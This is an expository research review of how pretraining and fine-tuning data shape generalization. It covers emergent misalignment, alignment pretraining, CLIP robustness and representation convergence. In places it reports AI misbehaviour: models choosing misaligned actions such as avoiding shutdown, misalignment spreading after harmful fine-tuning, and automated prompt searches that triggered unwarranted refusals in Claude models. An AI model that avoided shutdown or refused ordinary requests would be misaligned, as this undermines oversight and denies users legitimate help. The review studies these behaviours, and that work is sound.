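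The type of task also affects how far misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers for one combination and tested them on the others. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic.

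Zhang and colleagues found that this unevenness is partly predictable. A linear model given only the activations each test question produced before the harmful fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. This held whether the activations came from the pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one. Different harmful datasets still produced different patterns from the same starting model, so the result depended on both the starting model and the data.

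### New facts built on old ones

Narrow fine-tuning can also teach facts, which a model may or may not extend to related cases. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this with invented facts whose pattern depends on something the model already knows. They replaced the answers to a relation, such as the continent of each place, with arbitrary animals, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on sentences stating, for example, that the emblem of Italy in a certain novel shows the crab. The training data never mentioned continents. They tested whether the model would assign the crab to another European place, such as Munich.

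A model can fit the training sentences by memorizing each place separately or by connecting the animals to continents. Every model Mehri and Schütze tested learned all the training facts, so performance on them did not show which it had done. The experiment isolates the step in which a pretrained model supplies a rule that its training examples leave unstated. It is not a case of underspecification in the strict sense, because the new places come from the same relation and an ordinary held-out test shows which the model did.

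Mehri and Schütze used 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily a linear classifier could read the original relation from the model's representation of each subject. If $h$ is the representation of "Paris" inside the model, they reduced it to 16 numbers

$$z_k = \frac{v_k^\top (h - \mu)}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu$ is the average representation, $v_k$ is the $k$-th direction of greatest variation and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation along it. The classifier predicted the continent from a weighted sum of these numbers, and its accuracy on places it had not seen, minus the accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer, gave the relation's linear readability.

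Across relations within each model, linear readability before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on new subjects afterwards. The model's ability to recall the original relation correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. With recall held constant, the correlation for readability was still 0.79 to 0.86, whereas the correlation for recall fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 with readability held constant. The correlation for readability was 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling jointly for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and the subjects' frequency in a large text corpus. New random labels and seeds barely changed the result.

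The errors provide more specific evidence, because fine-tuned models tended to repeat the classifier's mistakes, though most of their errors had other causes. If a model wrongly gave Munich the zebra, the label for Asia, the researchers checked whether the classifier had also ranked Asia highly for Munich. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

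Linear readability, like Lovering and colleagues' measure of extractability, is similar to the outcome it predicts, because the classifier and the fine-tuned model both learn a grouping from a few subjects and extend it to others using the same pretrained representations. Mehri and Schütze also did not test how changing a relation's representation affects what the model infers, so their evidence is correlational. They do show that recall is a poor guide to what a model will infer. A developer who confirms that a model knows which continent Munich is in still can't be sure that fine-tuning will use that knowledge.

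### Changing what models read about AI

If pretraining supplies the missing rule, changing the pretraining text should change the rule. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the discussion of AI systems in the pretraining text. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary web text for one model and the same text with most discussion of AI removed for another. For the other two, they added about 1% generated documents to the ordinary text, describing AI systems that behaved badly in one case and well in the other.

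The test had 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. Of these, 2,671 came from articles, and the generated documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

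| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to new scenarios, while those about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, so they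 did little to specify how the models should behave in scenarios about shutdown or deception.

After post-training, however, the model pretrained on text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

Each version was pretrained only once, so differences of a few points could come from the seed. The seed is less likely to explain the effect of the documents about aligned AI, because some models that received them only in the last 10% of training started from the same checkpoint as the ordinary model and changed even more before post-training. The scenarios are simple two-way choices, however, and a model that picks the right option may behave differently when it acts over many steps.

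In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents for models of up to 3 billion weights. Models trained with the reflections from the beginning made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Adding the reflections only near the end did not improve these choices, though it did make the models harder to trick into harmful answers. Timing mattered less in Tice and colleagues' experiment, where documents added late worked nearly as well after post-training as documents included throughout (15.2% misaligned choices against 13.2%).

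The two interventions differ in ways that could explain this. Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems in situations like those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues taught general values and tested them on unfamiliar dilemmas. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank if the post-training conversations did not match the character established in the reflections. Pretraining made that character available, but whether the model adopted it still depended on later training data.

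Neither result implies that better pretraining text prevents a model from adopting the general rule after narrow fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues report that their documents about aligned AI did not reduce emergent misalignment. The same change in pretraining can therefore affect a model's default choices and its inferences from new, harmful data differently.

Askin and colleagues changed how far narrow fine-tuning spreads in an artificial language. They pretrained a small network from scratch on tasks with two valid answers each, trained it to prefer the first answer everywhere, and then trained it to give the second answer for one combination of topic and task. Raising the share of second answers in the pretraining data made the preference for them spread further after fine-tuning on a hard task. The second answers were harmful only because the researchers labeled them so. The experiment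 therefore shows that pretraining frequencies can affect generalization, but it does not settle what changes a language model's inferences about the assistant it is imitating.

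## Whether larger scale removes the ambiguity or moves it

Tice and colleagues changed how a model behaved, even after post-training, by adding new documents equal to about 1% of its pretraining text. The result is equally consistent with the view that better pretraining resolves the ambiguity that later training leaves and the view that it only moves the choice into the pretraining text. Splitting each view into testable premises would help decide between them.

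### Two arguments and a third view

Larger scale would remove most of the ambiguity, even when the task data contain no counterexamples to a spurious correlation, if three claims hold. First, a larger corpus contains cases that break most spurious correlations, such as cows on beaches instead of on grass. Second, larger models learn features from these cases that separate the intended property from the spurious one. Third, fine-tuning keeps those features and relies on them.

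The argument that larger scale only moves the ambiguity is that the task data still fit several rules, however large the pretrained model is, and the starting weights determine which rule the model learns. Those weights depend on the pretraining data and seed. If this holds, the task data leave the choice of rule as open as before, and the choice depends on pretraining.

Both arguments could be partly right, since a choice that has moved to pretraining may still be made correctly every time. The disagreement is about how much the outcome changes when pretraining changes.

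On a third view, moving the ambiguity into pretraining is itself progress. A broad corpus constrains a model in many more ways than one task dataset does, so pretraining should leave fewer choices open than the task data did.

A larger network can usually compute everything a smaller one can and more, so the set of near-optimal predictors $F^*$ stays the same or grows. Any benefit of scale therefore has to come from training returning a better member of $F^*$.

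### Which cases a larger corpus contains

CLIP is the usual example of robustness from large-scale pretraining, but it differs from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in more than the amount of training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of its effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption.

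To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained the same network on these images with either the captions or class labels. Both kinds of model fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, and that line was far below OpenAI's CLIP.

They then took 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness, and trained a network on the images alone. They fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts or using a contrastive loss on ImageNet did not explain CLIP's robustness either.

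Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as a cause by relying on earlier work by Taori and others, which found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. That left only the kind of images as a cause. As in the linear example, more data of the same kind does not increase effective robustness, but more varied data can.

Two later studies, led by the same researcher, tested which part of the varied data matters and reached opposite conclusions. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) suspected that CLIP had seen images like the test images during training. LAION-400M, a public web dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in the test set ImageNet Sketch. For each test sketch, they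 removed every training image that was more similar to it than any picture in ImageNet was, as measured by a CLIP model. In total, they removed 8.3 million of 201 million images.

A 2023 study removed training images similar to the test images and retrained CLIP on the rest. CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, but a model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score only about 14%. The study concluded that similarity to the test images cannot be the main reason for CLIP's performance.

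*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found a gap in that test. The 2023 training data still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions after pruning against all six test sets. A model could have learned what sketches look like from drawings of cats and what dogs look like from photographs, then combined the two to recognize a sketch of a dog.

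To rule this out, the 2024 team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. They extracted about 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions, then trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on different mixtures of 57 million images. The table gives accuracy in percent on the test sets after the team removed pictures of the wrong kind.

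| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million renditions, the rest photographs | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random part of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained only on photographs is the most accurate of the four on photographs but less than half as accurate as the others on renditions. Training on photographs alone therefore doesn't determine how a model treats drawings, which depends on whether the corpus includes them. Here, larger scale moves the ambiguity into the makeup of the corpus, and the outcome is good because the web happens to contain many drawings.

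The gap did not narrow with scale. On most rendition sets, the photograph-only model reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on a random part of LAION, whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million. The filter's 98% precision still allows about a million misclassified images among the 57 million, and these may have helped with renditions. If so, photographs alone would do even worse. The largest training set is small next to the billions of images used to train some CLIP models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the ratio to hold at that scale but have not tested it.

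The same study partly supports the argument that larger scale removes the ambiguity. On shifted test sets made of photographs, such as ObjectNet, the photograph-only model had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Web photographs are varied enough to cover those shifts. Broad pretraining also made the missing cases easier to learn, since models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

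### Rare cases and fixed proportions

Drawings are common on the web, but many other things are not. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets occur in five pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million images. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. They compared these counts with how well 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators performed on each concept.

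Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its number of training examples, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying that number. If ten times as many examples add 10 points of accuracy, adding another 10 points would take a hundred times the original number. The relationship held after the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, and it also held in models trained only on synthetic images. This is a correlation across concepts, and common things may also be easier to recognize, but the two controls make a simple overlap between training and test images an unlikely explanation.

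More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Largely the same concepts were rare in every dataset. The datasets came from different sources and were filtered differently, yet the correlation between their concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Higher-capacity models were closing the gap, gaining about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point on ImageNet. Part of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than rarity, since a tropical kingbird looks like several other birds.

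These counts measure whether a concept appears at all. Spurious correlations depend on how often the concept appears without the feature that usually accompanies it, and a larger crawl of the same web doesn't change that proportion. If 990 of 1,000 cows in a corpus stand on grass, a corpus ten times larger will have about 9,900 cows on grass and 100 elsewhere. A predictor that uses the grass loses the same share of accuracy in both.

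The larger corpus still helps because it contains more counterexamples in total, and a model that reads it once takes more training steps. In the linear example, rarer counterexamples only delayed the switch to the intended rule. But when the companion feature carries real information about the label, the best predictor for the corpus uses that feature, and more data of the same kind reinforces its use. Larger corpora therefore support the first premise of the removal argument for correlations that fail often enough in web data, but they give no general protection against correlations that rarely fail there.

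### What larger models do with what they know

The argument that scale removes the ambiguity also requires fine-tuning to use the good features. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this from large language models in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a false claim. The examples show when a behaviour is appropriate but seldom when it isn't, so they fit several rules. Each dataset also has quirks of wording and format that the model can use as cues for that behaviour.

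Most of the experiments use Tülu 3, an open version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose developers published all their post-training data. One of its datasets teaches the model to reject false premises and includes about 250 questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. These examples fit the intended rule of rejecting false attributions, but they fit a cruder rule of rejecting any question of this form just as well. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he did not invent it.

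Murray and colleagues retrained the model to find the source of the error. False rejections fell when they removed the questions with false premises, and also when they added questions about true inventions with correct answers. In all these runs, the model still rejected more than 90% of false attributions. Counterexamples in the fine-tuning data therefore resolved an ambiguity that pretraining had either left open or resolved only until post-training began.

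Another dataset, which made up 6.8% of the first stage of post-training, caused a similar problem in mathematics. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appeared in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its answers called a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes invents the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

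A larger pretrained model might resist such cues. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and all three share the data for the first stage of post-training. For each cue, Murray and colleagues took test prompts without it, added it, and measured how much the associated behaviour increased. They compared three pairs of cue and behaviour:

- questions in Malay or Indonesian, and unusually short answers
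- the phrase "Write a Python function", and code with no introductory sentence
- a story about a character in a mathematics question, and a particular format for the solution

The smallest model picked up the correlations most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree, with no clear trend by size. A model fifty times larger was still susceptible to the same quirks in the data.

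The comparison covers only three correlations, and short answers or a missing introduction do little harm, so there was little reason for the larger models to avoid them. It varies model size, so it cannot show whether a broader pretraining corpus would help. The later stages of post-training were similar but not identical across sizes. In the 8-billion-weight model, these stages strengthened some learned correlations and weakened others without removing them.

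Murray and colleagues also searched for such failures in commercial models with an automated tool that keeps rewriting prompts until they trigger a chosen behaviour at the wrong time. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 denied the equation in all 20 attempts when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never did so when the prompt was just "2+5=7?". The model can clearly do the arithmetic, but whether it does so depends on the wording.

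The search produced unwarranted refusals in 100% of its final prompts for Haiku 4.5 and in 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model from the same company. But Opus focused too narrowly on the task when the user was in distress in 39% of final prompts, compared with 12% for Haiku. These figures show how easily the search found failures, not how often users encounter them. The models also differ in their training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of scale. Models from other companies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, also had such failures.

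The arithmetic example suggests a weakness in the argument that scale removes the ambiguity. Larger models have better features, but post-training can still tie a behaviour to a cue unrelated to those features. The behaviour also depends on the setting. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, which describe the intended behaviour at length, greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but did not eliminate them.

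### Whether pretraining makes the choice

The argument that scale moves the ambiguity assumes that task data fit several rules, and this assumption also needs checking. It is true by construction in experiments that leave out the counterexamples, and nearly true of post-training data. It is less true of benchmarks such as CelebA, where much of the failure is misspecification and there is no open choice between rules for pretraining to settle.

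The premise that the starting weights select the rule is well supported by comparisons of models with different starting weights on the same ambiguous examples. The two versions of GPT-3 that Si and colleagues tested followed different rules on the same prompts, and RoBERTa models with more pretraining followed the linguistic rule more often. The Tülu 3 models are a counterexample, because they all learned the same correlations despite starting from three different sets of weights.

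One explanation is that the post-training data left little undetermined. In another experiment by Murray and colleagues, Tülu 3 tended to end its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase follows 93% of such problems in the data, over 100,000 examples. Models trained without it never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. In a case like this, the ambiguity has neither disappeared nor moved, because the model learned an accidental pattern in the fine-tuning data. Another explanation is that all large language models find wording and format easy to extract, and so make the same choice from any starting point. For most of the correlations, the experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

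The last premise is that the starting weights depend on the data and the seed, but they depend on each to a different degree. Removing all drawings from the corpus greatly changed CLIP's behaviour. Replacing one web crawl with another would probably change it less, because the same concepts are common or rare in both. Models trained on different crawls would tend to share blind spots, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

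Evidence on the effect of the pretraining seed comes from small models. D'Amour and colleagues, Yang and Park, and others repeated the pretraining of language models with at most a few hundred million weights, and doing the same for much larger models would be very expensive. In the OLMo3 comparison, the larger model did better but its results still varied between checkpoints, which is weak evidence that scale reduces such variation without eliminating it.

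### Whether a broad corpus leaves fewer choices

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) states the third view most clearly. It argues that neural networks trained on different data, and even on images and text, are converging on the same internal representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues in part that every training example and every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. It also argues that larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists, and that networks favour simple fits, larger ones more strongly. If these arguments are right, models trained on most of the internet have few solutions left to choose from, and most of the ambiguity that moved into pretraining would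 disappear there.

However, these constraints rule out only solutions that fail on the corpus. In the linear example, a thousand pretraining tasks in which the object and the background always match determine their relative weight no better than one such task does, while a single task that separates them determines it. Similarly, training photograph-only CLIP models on 14 times as many photographs did not bring their accuracy on renditions any closer to that of models trained on mixed data. A broad corpus leaves fewer choices open, but which ones it settles depends on its contents.

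The representation on which models might converge also matters. Huh and colleagues derive it for an idealized world and for a family of models trained to tell whether two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity that such a model assigns to the pair equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$K(x_a, x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}$$

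Pointwise mutual information compares how often $x_a$ occurs near $x_b$ with how often $x_a$ occurs in general. If grass appears in 20% of all scenes and in 60% of scenes with cows, the value for cows and grass is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and the model places the two close together. The shared representation therefore captures which things occur together, including spurious correlations.

Similarly, Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the social biases in their data less and to reflect them more accurately. Reflecting the data accurately does not solve the problem for a developer whose spurious feature is common on the web.

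### How strong the convergence is

Huh and colleagues measure convergence by feeding the same inputs to two models and finding each input's nearest neighbours in each model's representation. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average share of neighbours the two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also compared language models with vision models, using captions and their pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

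The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, meaning they shared about one nearest neighbour in six. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects strong agreement with some noise or large remaining differences. They also found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet reduced its agreement with language models. Wortsman and colleagues found that the same step reduced CLIP's robustness.

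*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and this baseline grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of inputs. Wider models therefore look more alike. Scores based on shared neighbours are barely affected, because chance agreement is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, or about 1% with ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs.

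Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. The expected excess grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs of layers. Going from two 12-layer models (144 pairs) to two 80-layer models (6,400 pairs) raises this bound by about a third.

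Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which input goes with which representation in one of the models and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. A real score counts only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, the trend towards agreement in overall geometry largely disappeared. Agreement remained on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues propose the narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours.

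According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the correction for searching over layers can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, so whether the global geometry converges is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

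### Similar representations and different behaviour

Two models can have identical representations and still behave differently on a stress test. In the linear example, the models that started from (3, 0) and (0, 3) represent every picture by the same two numbers, so their inputs are identical under any similarity measure. They still give opposite answers for an object against the wrong background, because their final weights differ. The same holds for real networks whose frozen features support both a more robust and a less robust final layer.

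Averages also hide disagreement on the inputs that matter. If two models had the same neighbours for every input except the 1% where a spurious feature misleads, their similarity score would still be close to 0.99, just as a predictor that fails on rare counterexamples loses almost no held-out accuracy. To use similarity as evidence about underspecification, researchers would have to measure it on the stress-test inputs.

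*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that they agreed mainly in the layers that process the input, not in the computations that produce the answer. The agreement was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture. The paper concludes that the results limit the scope of the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it.

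*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related conceptual objection. It argues that without a stronger test of what a representation is about, the hypothesis risks "mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation", and that a better version would examine how models use their representations in tasks.

Yang and Park copied a good model's internal map into a bad one and showed that a difference in representation can matter a great deal. If large models converged on the representation that a particular task needs, that would remove one cause of variation between pretraining seeds, but the final layer and the fine-tuning data could still lead the models to different rules.

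Huh and colleagues restrict the hypothesis to models that must do well on many tasks. They note that a shortcut detached from reality may be more efficient for a narrow purpose. Fine-tuning a model on a single dataset gives it such a purpose.
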